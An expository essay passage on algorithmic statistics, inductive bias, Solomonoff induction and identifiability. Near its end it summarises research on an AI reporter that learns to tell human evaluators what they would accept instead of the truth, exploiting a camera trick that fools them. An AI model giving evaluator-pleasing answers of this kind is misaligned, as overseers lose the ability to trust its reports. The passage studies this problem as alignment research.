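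The easiest test was a black-and-white picture of a cross, 64 by 64 pixels, in which the researchers inverted 377 of the 4,096 pixels. The minimal sufficient statistic had only three wrong pixels. It compressed to 260 bits, compared with 3,179 for the noisy picture. A simple method that inverted a pixel if at least five of its eight neighbours had the other colour left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross. It examined only those neighbours, so it could not represent a long straight line.

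For text, de Rooij and Vitányi took a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and made 68 random insertions, deletions and replacements in it. They also gave the compressor the rest of the novel's first two chapters. The method reduced the number of errors from 68 to 46. It corrected 26, left 20 unchanged, changed 22 to something else that was wrong, and introduced four new ones. Some of the wrong changes produced real words. For example, the noise had turned "learned" into "JeaFned", and the method changed that to "yearned". A compressor that uses only the frequencies of letter strings has little basis for choosing "learned" over "yearned".

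The hardest test was a small greyscale picture of a mouse with random noise added to every pixel. The minimal sufficient statistic looked fairly good, but the difference between it and the original showed light and dark patches, so the method had removed some of the picture along with the noise. Blurring the noisy picture came closer to the original, although the researchers had used the original to choose the best amount of blur. Without the added noise, the only sufficient statistic the method found was the picture itself, as it should be for a picture with hardly any noise.

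De Rooij and Vitányi concluded that the method tends to underfit slightly, selecting a model simpler than the best one. This happened only in the mouse test. In the other two denoising tests, the method selected the best model found. They attribute the underfitting to the compressor, which encodes noise inefficiently. It needed 2,736 bits for the cross's inverted pixels, while a plain index of their positions takes about 1,810. With such a compressor, moving structure into the second part of the code can appear to take fewer bits than it does.

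The researchers also chose objects whose regularities their compressor could detect. They would not have expected it to do well on the digits of π, which an ideal learner would compress easily. The experiments therefore show that regularity can be separated from noise when the noise is random and the compressor suits the data, but they don't test how an ideal learner would separate them.

### No algorithm can find the division in general

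The most obvious objection is that the division is uncomputable. Vereshchagin and Shen report that no algorithm can, in general, work out how complex a model of the data x must be before it is nearly sufficient, even if the algorithm is given both x and its exact complexity and is allowed an error of a tenth of x's length.

As with K, a program can approach the answer, but we can't tell when it has reached it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe one that runs all programs of up to k bits and always keeps the smallest set found so far that contains x. The objection is no worse for an ideal learner than the same objection to M, but it means that a real machine's division into signal and noise is always provisional. Vereshchagin and Shen likewise note that future scientists might discover a regularity in data that we now attribute to tosses of a fair coin.

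### Data with no simple model

Some datasets have no good division into regularity and noise. According to Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, Kolmogorov defined the structure function in a 1973 talk in Tallinn and asked what shapes its curve can take. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed in 2004 that almost any shape occurs, provided that the curve falls by at least one bit for each extra bit of model complexity. For some strings, therefore, the only sufficient model is about as complex as the data.

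*From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that mathematicians can prove that strings with high sophistication exist, but can't prove that any particular string is one of them, because Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what we can prove about the complexity of particular strings. Things that look richly structured usually have low sophistication. For example, two fluids form intricate patterns as they mix, but with unlimited compute a short program could reproduce them from the laws of motion and some random initial data. The paper therefore defines structure for observers with limited compute.

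One could reply that data without a simple model hardly ever occur. Vereshchagin and Shen give a theorem about any random process that a computer program can carry out. The chance that the process's output needs a model that exceeds the program's complexity by more than d bits is at most 2^(−d), apart from logarithmic terms in the complexity. For d = 20, 2^(−d) is less than one in a million. So if a computable process with a short description produced the data, a division into regularity and noise almost certainly exists.

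Vovk reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a particular process. He uses the universal measure, a counterpart of M for finite objects. Among objects with a complexity above a, those that don't fit any model a tenth as complex as themselves have a total universal measure of about 2^(−a/10), up to a constant factor. In an earlier paper, he found that objects without a simple model are abundant, but there he limited the model's complexity to a fixed number that did not grow with the object. He also offers an interpretation that he calls very speculative: if we don't expect physical processes to produce outcomes from a class with a tiny universal measure, then complex objects in nature should have comparatively simple models.

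### Models that describe the halting problem

Vereshchagin and Shen raise a more troubling objection about what the best models contain. They run every program of up to m bits in parallel and list the outputs in the order they appear. They then split the list into groups whose sizes are distinct powers of two, largest first, so 13 outputs form groups of eight, four and one. They call the group that contains x a canonical model of x. For any model of x, there is a canonical one that is at least as simple and fits at least as well, up to logarithmic terms.

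But a canonical model contains only information about how many strings have short descriptions. Someone who knew that number could work out which short programs eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The number doesn't depend on the dataset x, so a person who looked only for the shortest two-part code might get a model that, in Vereshchagin and Shen's words, "had nothing to do with x". *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) confirms that a minimal sufficient statistic can be used to solve the halting problem for programs up to a certain length, and shows that it can also contain some noise.

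The objection has little force for most data. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Péter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi, shows that the overwhelming majority of strings have a very simple minimal sufficient statistic. The exceptions are "exotic" strings, which share a lot of information with the halting problem. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* discusses a remark by Levin which suggests that such strings exist mathematically but are unlikely to occur in nature. But if the statistic for ordinary data is very simple, it also contains very little information, and the arbitrary facts that a learner needs are in the other part of the code.

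A second reply is to require models to be strong. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, call a model strong if a short program that halts on every input can find it from the data. The model "alternating with exactly 100 flips" is strong because a program can count the bits that break the alternation in any string. The paper describes a string that has a strong model, but for which no canonical model of similar size and complexity is strong, whichever simple way of listing the outputs is used.

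A strong model is essentially one class in a simple scheme for sorting all possible strings, so it reflects a rule that also applies to other data. This seems closer to what people mean by a regularity. But some strings have no strong minimal sufficient statistic, and Vereshchagin and Shen acknowledge that the approach leaves many questions open.

### Recent definitions of structure

Researchers still use the two-part code to define structure. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) use it to define when a whole has structure that its parts lack. They measure how many bits it takes to describe the best model of the whole to someone who already has the best model of each part.

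They explain this with computer programs, where the model is a library of reusable functions. If a block of code appears once in each half of a program, turning it into a function shortens the whole program but neither half alone, so the shortest library for the whole contains a function that neither half's library has. Two unrelated programs share nothing, so their joint library is the two separate libraries combined, and the measure is close to zero. Elmoznino and colleagues also used computable approximations to search for strings and images that score highly, and obtained nested patterns with recognisable parts. Their measure depends on the class of models one allows, and so on which regularities that class can express.

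*The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) applies the same division to networks of interacting units. The model is the list of which units interact, and the second part is the rule for how they interact. For components of a given complexity, the description is least wasteful when you can infer a lot about the rule from the list of connections.

*Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) defines structure through symmetry. Two strings belong to the same class if a transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other. For example, if the transformations are all the ways of rearranging positions, each class contains the strings with a given number of 1s. Allowing every possible transformation recovers the full theory of strong models, which has too many models to search. Banerjee proved that any collection of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple structure. If a search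 finds no good model, then the data have little structure of the chosen kind, but they may still have structure of another kind.

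## The view that no learner succeeds without an inductive bias

Banerjee's result about symmetries is an instance of a more general claim. A learner can go beyond its data only by making assumptions, and assumptions that help it in some situations will mislead it in others. Sterkenburg calls this a basic lesson of machine learning and finds the same idea among Bayesian philosophers, many of whom hold that nobody can justify a prior in an absolute sense. People who take this view accept the theorems about the universal mixture M but deny that M is free of bias, because it has a list of hypotheses and a set of weights like any other mixture.

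### A function with two hidden labels

The best-known argument for the view comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal that are either tasty or not. Each bowl has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of bowl, each written as three bits. Suppose a learner knows whether six of these kinds are tasty and must predict whether the other two are.

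| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |

The known labels fit the rule "the label is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s", which predicts 0 for 110 and 1 for 111. But four functions agree with the known labels, one for each way of assigning the two hidden labels. Both of the rule's predictions are right for one of these functions, one is right for two of them, and neither is right for the last. The same is true of any other pair of predictions. So if all 256 functions of three bits are equally likely, every learner gets half of the hidden labels right on average. More compute wouldn't help, since the learner can already list all four functions.

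Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorems to cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning methods on data held back from training and keeps the best. Averaged over all possible functions, keeping the worst method would work equally well on unseen cases. Wolpert doesn't recommend doing so, but he argues that scientists who prefer cross-validation rely on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

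A learner also needs a bias to recognise errors. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the table shows a 1 for input 101, which breaks the odd-number rule. A learner that starts with all 256 functions equally likely gives this label a 90% probability of being correct, whatever the other five labels are, because it considers "odd number of 1s, except at 101" as likely in advance as the odd-number rule itself. A second learner gives the odd-number rule a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all the functions. The six labels have a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 0.059, under the rule and 0.016 under the even spread. The rule's probability therefore rises to 79%, and the second learner gives the label for 101 an 81% probability of being wrong, compared with the first learner's 10% from the same data.

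### What no free lunch implies

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that all learning methods are equally good. That conclusion depends on treating all functions as equally likely, which makes each unseen label a fair coin toss however many labels the learner has seen. They quote earlier critics who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, no method beats the others in such a universe. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that someone who gives all sequences equal probability is certain in advance that the world is irregular, and so is not neutral.

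Wolpert replies that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. He also proves a version that averages over all probability distributions on functions, so a method that does better under some distributions must do worse under others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the new average has the same problem, because it weights all distributions equally and nobody has justified that either.

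They defend a weaker statement that doesn't require an average. For any method that takes only data and returns a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. For example, a learner that applies the odd-number rule fails if the labels for 110 and 111 are exceptions, while a learner that expects those exceptions succeeds. This is enough to show that every such method has an inductive bias, and that this bias makes it fail in some situations where learning was possible.

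Many standard methods take as input both the data and a class of hypotheses chosen by the user. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can justify these methods relative to that class. Cross-validation is better than its opposite in this sense, because learning theory guarantees that it does well relative to whatever class the user supplies.

M's convergence theorem also gives a relative guarantee, for the class of all computable sources. It is consistent with no free lunch. The fair coin is in that class, and if it is the true source, M's forecasts approach one half, which is the best any predictor can do. Some researchers have used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that there is a free lunch. Wolpert responds that they have simply assumed a prior that favours short programs and then shown that some methods do better under it. This seems right, but the assumption behind M, that some program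 could calculate the source's probabilities, is still much weaker than those behind most methods.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer, however large, can run M or any other predictor that learns every computable source. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal formal method of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

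Any predictor that a program can run does no better than guessing on some computable sequence. That sequence can be built one bit at a time. If the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is more than one half, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 50%, so its log loss is at least one bit per symbol. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule to its output. A rival predictor that contained this program would predict every bit with certainty.

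This construction easily defeats Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s 1s in n bits. The rule's first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The forecast rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, which makes the third bit 1, and then rises to 3/5, which makes the fourth bit 0. The sequence continues to alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Although this pattern is simple, the rule's total log loss over the first 1,000 bits is more than 1,000 bits. If we added alternation to the predictor's hypotheses, the same construction would produce another sequence that defeats the improved predictor.

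So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. M can learn them all only because no program can calculate its forecasts. An ideal learner with unlimited time is therefore still not universal if each forecast must come from a calculation that eventually finishes. If it can complete infinitely many steps before each forecast, it can use M, but it is no longer a computer.

The sequence that defeats a predictor in Putnam's proof is hard to compute. For example, if a predictor mixes all programs that need less than a trillion steps per bit, the sequence built to defeat it must need at least a trillion. Otherwise its program would be in the mixture and the predictor would learn it. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a powerful learner to fail on sources that take much less computing than the learner does. The argument is more of a concern if the data come from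 an opponent who can run the learner.

### Semi-computable predictors do not escape

Levin's version of M seems at first to avoid Putnam's argument. M is semi-computable, which means that no program can calculate M(x) exactly, but a program can produce estimates that rise towards it by running more and more programs for longer and longer. M is on Levin's extended list of semi-computable hypotheses and dominates all of them. It would then be universal for a class that includes it, which Putnam showed to be impossible for computable predictors.

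But a forecast is a ratio, M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise, so the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall. It eventually settles on the right value, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one, and nothing indicates when this has happened.

Sterkenburg proves by contradiction that M's forecasts are not semi-computable. If they were, a program could produce estimates of them that only rise, and could use those estimates to build a sequence. It would write 1s and keep improving the estimates until one showed that M's forecast of another 1 exceeds one half, which must happen eventually because M learns the sequence of all 1s. It would then write a 0, add 1s until the same thing happened again, write another 0, and continue in this way. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's forecasts should converge on it. But M gives more than one half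 to the wrong bit at each of the infinitely many 0s, so its forecasts do not converge and therefore cannot be semi-computable.

We could relax the requirement again and accept any predictor whose forecasts a program can approach in the limit. Sterkenburg notes that the same proofs then apply at the next level and every level after it. Anyone who uses such a predictor also has to decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

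### The choice of universal computer

M's weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal computer. Once we choose two universal computers, the complexities they assign to the same data differ by at most a fixed constant, which matters less and less as the data grow. But if we fix the data first and then choose the computers, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it.

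Suppose the clerk's sheet has 1,000 lines, and two hypotheses fit them equally well. One is "addition with 10% random slips", which takes 100 bits on an ordinary computer. The other, which takes 130 bits, is the same up to line 1,000, but after that the clerk stops carrying. M therefore gives ordinary addition 2^30 times as much weight, or about a billion times.

A different computer could run the hypothesis that the clerk stops carrying whenever a program begins with 0. If a program begins with 1 followed by a fixed password of 10,000 bits, this computer runs the rest of the program as the ordinary computer would. It is universal because it can still run everything. The strange hypothesis now takes one bit and ordinary addition takes 10,101, so M favours the strange hypothesis by a factor of 2^10,100. The 1,000 lines can't change these odds, so M will predict 62 for 27 + 45.

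More data would correct M eventually. If the clerk goes on carrying, each new sum that needs a carry shifts the odds towards ordinary addition by about 5.6 bits on average. M would therefore get about 1,800 such sums wrong before switching to ordinary addition. The convergence theorem still holds, since it allows M to lose as many bits as the true source's description contains, which is now 10,101.

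Computers that nobody designed to mislead can favor some outputs too. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) uses a tiny computer with five instructions that reads and writes bits on a tape. The tape starts full of 0s, so 0s are easy to produce. When Ozelim and Zenil weighted the computer's programs by length, the first output bit had only a 27.8% chance of being 1. They removed this bias by making the computer treat 0 and 1 symmetrically.

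The choice of computer can do lasting harm if the learner also chooses its actions. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied such cases in 2015 as "bad universal priors". For example, a universal computer could give a very short description to the hypothesis that deviating from one fixed routine always leads to permanent disaster. An agent with that prior would never deviate, so it would never get the evidence that could correct its prior.

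### Natural computers and the limits of approximation

Hutter responds to the problem of choice by saying that we should use a natural computer. Ordinary programming languages can simulate one another with fairly short programs, so the constants between them are small. A computer with a 10,000-bit password is clearly not natural in this sense. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* cites some evidence for this view, from comparisons in which several kinds of small computer ranked strings by complexity in broadly similar ways, but notes that the constant can still matter a great deal for short strings.

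Defining a natural computer is harder. The password computer looks strange because ordinary programs are so long on it, but someone who started with that computer could say the same of ours, on which the one-bit hypothesis takes 130 bits. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for choosing one computer over another, but M's convergence is not one, because it holds for all universal computers. He adds that such arguments look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

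Another common reply is that the choice between versions of M stops mattering in the long run. Any two versions dominate each other, so their forecasts converge almost surely as the data grow. A common reply to the objection that M is uncomputable is to use a computable approximation. Sterkenburg reports an argument that these two replies can't be combined, because computable approximations need not converge with each other. By Putnam's proof, each one fails on some computable sequence that another may learn. On the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., Laplace's rule gives each bit a probability close to one half forever, while a predictor with alternation among its hypotheses soon becomes almost certain of every bit.

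A defender of Solomonoff induction therefore has to choose between M and an approximation that can actually be run. M converges whichever universal computer is used to define it, which excuses the choice of computer, but nobody can run M. The initial bias of an approximation may never disappear. This dilemma is serious for real machines, but an ideal learner that is allowed to be uncomputable avoids it, though its prior can still determine its forecasts while data are limited.

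### Occam's razor as a justification

Because M gives shorter programs more weight, some people see the convergence theorem as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts this because the proof needs only dominance, and M would dominate every hypothesis on its list under any positive weights that add up to at most one. If we gave a complicated hypothesis half the total weight, M's forecasts would still converge to those of whichever computable source produced the data.

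Even the preference for short programs depends on how we describe M. For example, we could base the weights on tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one, so that programs with many 1s weigh more than equally short programs with many 0s. Sterkenburg explains that this produces the same class of universal predictors. Any computable predictor also corresponds to some way of assigning code lengths to data, with shorter codes for data it gives higher probability. Every such predictor therefore favors data that are simple by some measure, so advice to prefer simplicity means little until someone specifies the measure.

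A learner with an infinite list of hypotheses does have to favour some of them. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so all the others must have less. But the mathematics doesn't determine which hypotheses to favour. If the learner should favour short programs in ordinary programming languages, it must be because of a fact about the world, that the sources we meet tend to have short descriptions in those languages.

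### Simple data and simple networks

Many researchers believe that the problems people actually face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a "weak assumption of machine learning". In 2024, Micah Goldblum and colleagues went further, arguing that real datasets are far simpler than randomly chosen ones and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields. If they are right, one general bias could work for a wide range of problems, and the no-free-lunch theorems would matter little in practice.

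In a 2025 experiment that Sterkenburg describes, Christopher Mingard and colleagues measured the bias of neural networks. They took a network that computes functions of several bits, like the three-bit function above, and set its parameters at random many times. The share of settings that produce each function is the network's prior probability for that function before training. They also estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated stretches. The prior probability roughly followed 2^(−complexity), and changing how they drew the random parameters made little difference.

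A prior proportional to 2^(−complexity) is a very strong bias towards simple functions. A Boolean function of seven bits assigns a label to each of 2^7 = 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39). Under the simplicity prior, a function with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A network with this prior will generalise well if the true function is simple.

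These results help explain why neural networks generalise, but they don't show that the networks have a universal prior. Lempel–Ziv compression misses rules that don't produce repetition, such as the one that generates the digits of π. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* therefore argues that such compressors are a weak test of whether a learner favours short programs. Mingard and colleagues, however, got similar results with other measures of complexity. Sterkenburg finds the match with real data interesting, but thinks it is only a starting point. Researchers would still need to work out which data this bias suits.

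### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

The same question arises for language models. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* supports the claim in its title by turning a trained model into a set of programs. Each program contains the model, a compressed version of some text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing it. The model's forecasts determine how far the text can be compressed, so a lower log loss makes the programs shorter. The sum of the programs' weights can't exceed M's probability for the text, and it rises as the model improves.

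If programs had to include a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, every program would be at least 112 billion bits long. The proof avoids this by building the trained model into the universal computer. This is allowed, because any universal computer will do, but a strange hypothesis can be built into the password computer in the same way. The computer now contains the bias that the model acquired in training, and the proof gives no reason to think that M on an ordinary computer would make similar forecasts.

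*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* argues against the claim, starting from the training objective. A model minimises its expected log loss by matching the probabilities in its training text, and nothing in that objective gives more weight to shorter programs. The paper accepts that a network could still learn to favour short programs. It also accepts the construction just described, but notes that a lower bound on M's probability can keep rising without getting close to M. A later version of the construction simply assumes that the bound is close to M.

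Each side also has experimental evidence. Supporters of the claim used their theory to predict that a model would learn a task better from examples it found difficult than from easy ones. This was true in all 12 comparisons, which covered four models and three text classification tasks. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points, with the largest in one small model's accuracy at detecting spam, which rose from 76.6% to 90.1%. However, almost any theory of learning would predict that a learner gains more from examples it gets wrong, and the experiment did not compare the difficult examples with randomly chosen ones.

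The opponents tested the regret guarantee, which says that a mixture loses at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, more than any predictor it gives a 10% weight. They gave 26 language models sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s and compared them with a simple code that predicts by counting, much as Laplace's rule does. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best model lost 4.5 bits more than the counting code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst model 128 more. So none of the models behaves like a mixture that gives counting a 10% weight.

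However, a mixture could give counting a much smaller weight, which would allow a larger excess loss. In tests of up to 256 digits, the excess loss of the three best models levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave counting a weight between 2^(−7) and 2^(−13). The excess loss of three other models kept growing. The researchers also had to ignore any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model. The test is therefore good evidence that the models don't closely resemble one particular mixture, but it can't rule out every version of M, because we can choose a universal computer that makes the allowed loss as large as we like.

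Sterkenburg argues that the dispute has little content unless the universal computer is specified. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal computer on which that predictor counts as an approximation of M. We only need to make the computer run nothing else within the approximation's limits on program length and running time. Language models approximate Solomonoff induction in this sense, but so do Laplace's rule and a predictor that always expects the opposite of what happened before.

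Ozelim and Zenil made the question more concrete by specifying a computer, their five-instruction machine. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and calculated exactly what a learner should predict if it weighted those programs by length. They then showed language models a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and asked for its output on a new input. Some models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 cases where the researchers could read a model's probabilities, a predictor that always gave equal chances to 0, 1 and stopping was closer to the exact answer. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones.

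Ozelim and Zenil do not call the difference irrational, because the models had no information about which machine had produced the examples. A model may update correctly from a different prior. Even the predictor that gives every outcome an equal chance is a mixture over the programs of a machine that can print symbols but can't repeat instructions. The experiment measures how far the models' bias is from that of one small machine, and a different machine could give a different ranking.

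## The view that data leave the world behind them undetermined

A learner with a suitable prior can still be unable to find out what produced its data. If two different worlds give every possible dataset the same probability, each observation multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same number, so the odds between them stay at their prior value, even with unlimited data and compute. This was true of the two offices, one with a single clerk and one with ten, but few people would care how many clerks filled in a sheet. On this view, the same thing happens with questions that matter more, such as which answers are true or whether a drug works.

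### Two rules that produce the same labels

Suppose someone labels three-bit inputs by the odd-number rule but flips each label independently with probability η. The rule gives the input 100 the label 1, so the recorded label is 1 with probability 1 − η.

Now suppose that the true rule is the opposite, giving the label 1 to inputs with an even number of 1s, and that the recorder flips labels with probability 1 − η. This rule gives 100 the label 0, which the recorder turns into a 1 with probability 1 − η, as before. The same is true of every input and any rule with two labels. Since the flips are independent, whole datasets also have the same probability in both cases. With η = 10%, no learner can distinguish the odd-number rule with a recorder who is right nine times in ten from the even-number rule with a recorder who is wrong nine times in ten.

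A preference for short programs hardly helps, because changing "odd" to "even" and 10% to 90% barely affects a program's length. In the universal mixture M, the two cases are a single hypothesis, as are the two offices. The learner has to assume that η is below one half, which makes the more common label for each input the true one.

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes a general form of this assumption as common in research on noisy labels. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes that each label appears more often on items of its own class than on those of any other class.

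With three classes, this assumption may not be enough. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give an example in which an item receives the three possible labels with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. The true classes could have probabilities of about 18%, 59% and 23%, or of about 13%, 70% and 17% with different error rates that produce the same label probabilities. Both explanations satisfy the assumption and make the second class the most likely, but one recorded label per item can't determine how likely it is.

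### Errors that depend on the input

If the flip rate can vary from input to input, any rule fits any data, because we can set the flip rate for each input to the share of its recorded labels that disagree with the rule. For example, the rule "always 1" fits the data from the odd-number rule if the recorder errs 10% of the time on inputs with an odd number of 1s and 90% of the time on the others.

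A learner that favours short programs would reject this explanation, because its description of the errors has to include the odd-number rule. But the same preference gives the wrong result for the clerk who never carries. One explanation is that the clerk is trying to add and always forgets to carry. Another is that the clerk is correctly performing a different operation that has no carrying. Both predict the same answers, but the second is shorter because it doesn't need to describe ordinary addition, so the learner would conclude that the sheet contains no errors.

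Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, accept that error rates are unidentifiable when they depend on the input, and add the assumption that the more similar two inputs are, the more similar their error rates should be. This counts against "always 1" in the example above, since 100 and 101 differ in one bit but would need error rates of 10% and 90%. It doesn't help with the clerk, whose true error rate jumps from zero to 100% between two very similar sums, 27 + 42 and 27 + 45, because only the second needs a carry. A learner that expected error rates to change gradually would again prefer the explanation in which the clerk makes no errors.

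### Separating goals from mistakes

The same difficulty arises when a learner observes what people do and tries to infer what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, which includes all of the person's biases and limitations, turns the reward function into behaviour, and the learner sees only the behaviour.

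Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

The clerk who never carries when adding could want correct totals but not know how to carry. He could also want to leave out the carries and succeed every time, or want to include them but always choose the option he wants least. He could even have no preferences and write these answers out of habit. A colleague would need to know which explanation is right to help him, but not to predict his next answer.

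Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity does not eliminate the stranger explanations. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a few more bits are enough to add "and the person wants exactly what the person does" or "and the person wants nothing". These explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible. The intended explanation has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. For example, it must include how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

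A learner that avoided these explanations would face another problem. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The changes add very little to the program's length. The learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

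Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in the argument. The results assume a reasonable programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended explanation takes one bit. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended explanation is much longer than the others. As support, they cite evidence that judgements of rationality depend on more than the behaviour being judged. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. But the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what people want.

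People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a learner given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

In the examples so far, the true explanation fits the data as well as its rivals, but it can also fit worse. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a planned series of actions. The designers want to add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers from people who have watched the videos.

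One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the predictor's inferences about the vault into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers whenever the people labeling the videos are right. They differ when, for example, a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

If the labels contain a consistent error, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does. Suppose people label 100,000 videos and a particular camera trick fools them in 1% of cases. A reporter that reports what happened and treats the wrong labels as random errors loses at least 0.081 bits per label on average, the entropy of a 1% error rate, or about 8,080 bits in total. A reporter that has also learned which trick fools people avoids almost all of this loss. Its program may be longer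 because it includes a model of the labellers, but the extra length is fixed, while the reduction in loss grows with the number of labels. Enough labels would therefore outweigh even a strong prior for the direct translator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. First, if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator would accept instead of honest ones. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that doesn't favor any particular one of the agents that perform optimally in training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

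Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second theorem with an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. The engineer is right about every example used in training but would miss some subtle faults. An agent that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's opinion would get the same score in training. The theorem shows that the wrong agent is possible, but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings, which could treat two agents differently even when they behave identically in training. Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

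Christiano and colleagues think mistakes in the labels are probably the more manageable part of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, using another AI system to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the reporter. These measures would reduce the human simulator's advantage, but even if the labels were perfect, both reporters would fit them equally well, and the learner's inductive bias would determine which one it learned.

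In this example, a system that predicts the camera's pictures after a thief has tampered with it must take the tampering into account, so the learner may have the truth available inside the predictor even if the reporter never outputs it. But the labels alone don't identify which part of the predictor to report.

### Observation and intervention

Another gap in the data concerns cause and effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe two worlds in which half of all patients take a drug. Half of those who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't. In the first world, the drug does nothing and recovery is like a coin toss. The second world has four equally common kinds of patient:

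| Kind of patient | Takes the drug | Recovers | Would recover if given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a learner can see only who takes the drug and who recovers, the two worlds produce identical records. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, half of the patients would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second. The drug would help patients of kind B, who never take it.

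A drug can also appear to help even though giving it to everyone would do harm. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug appears to help because doctors have been giving it to the patients who benefit from it.

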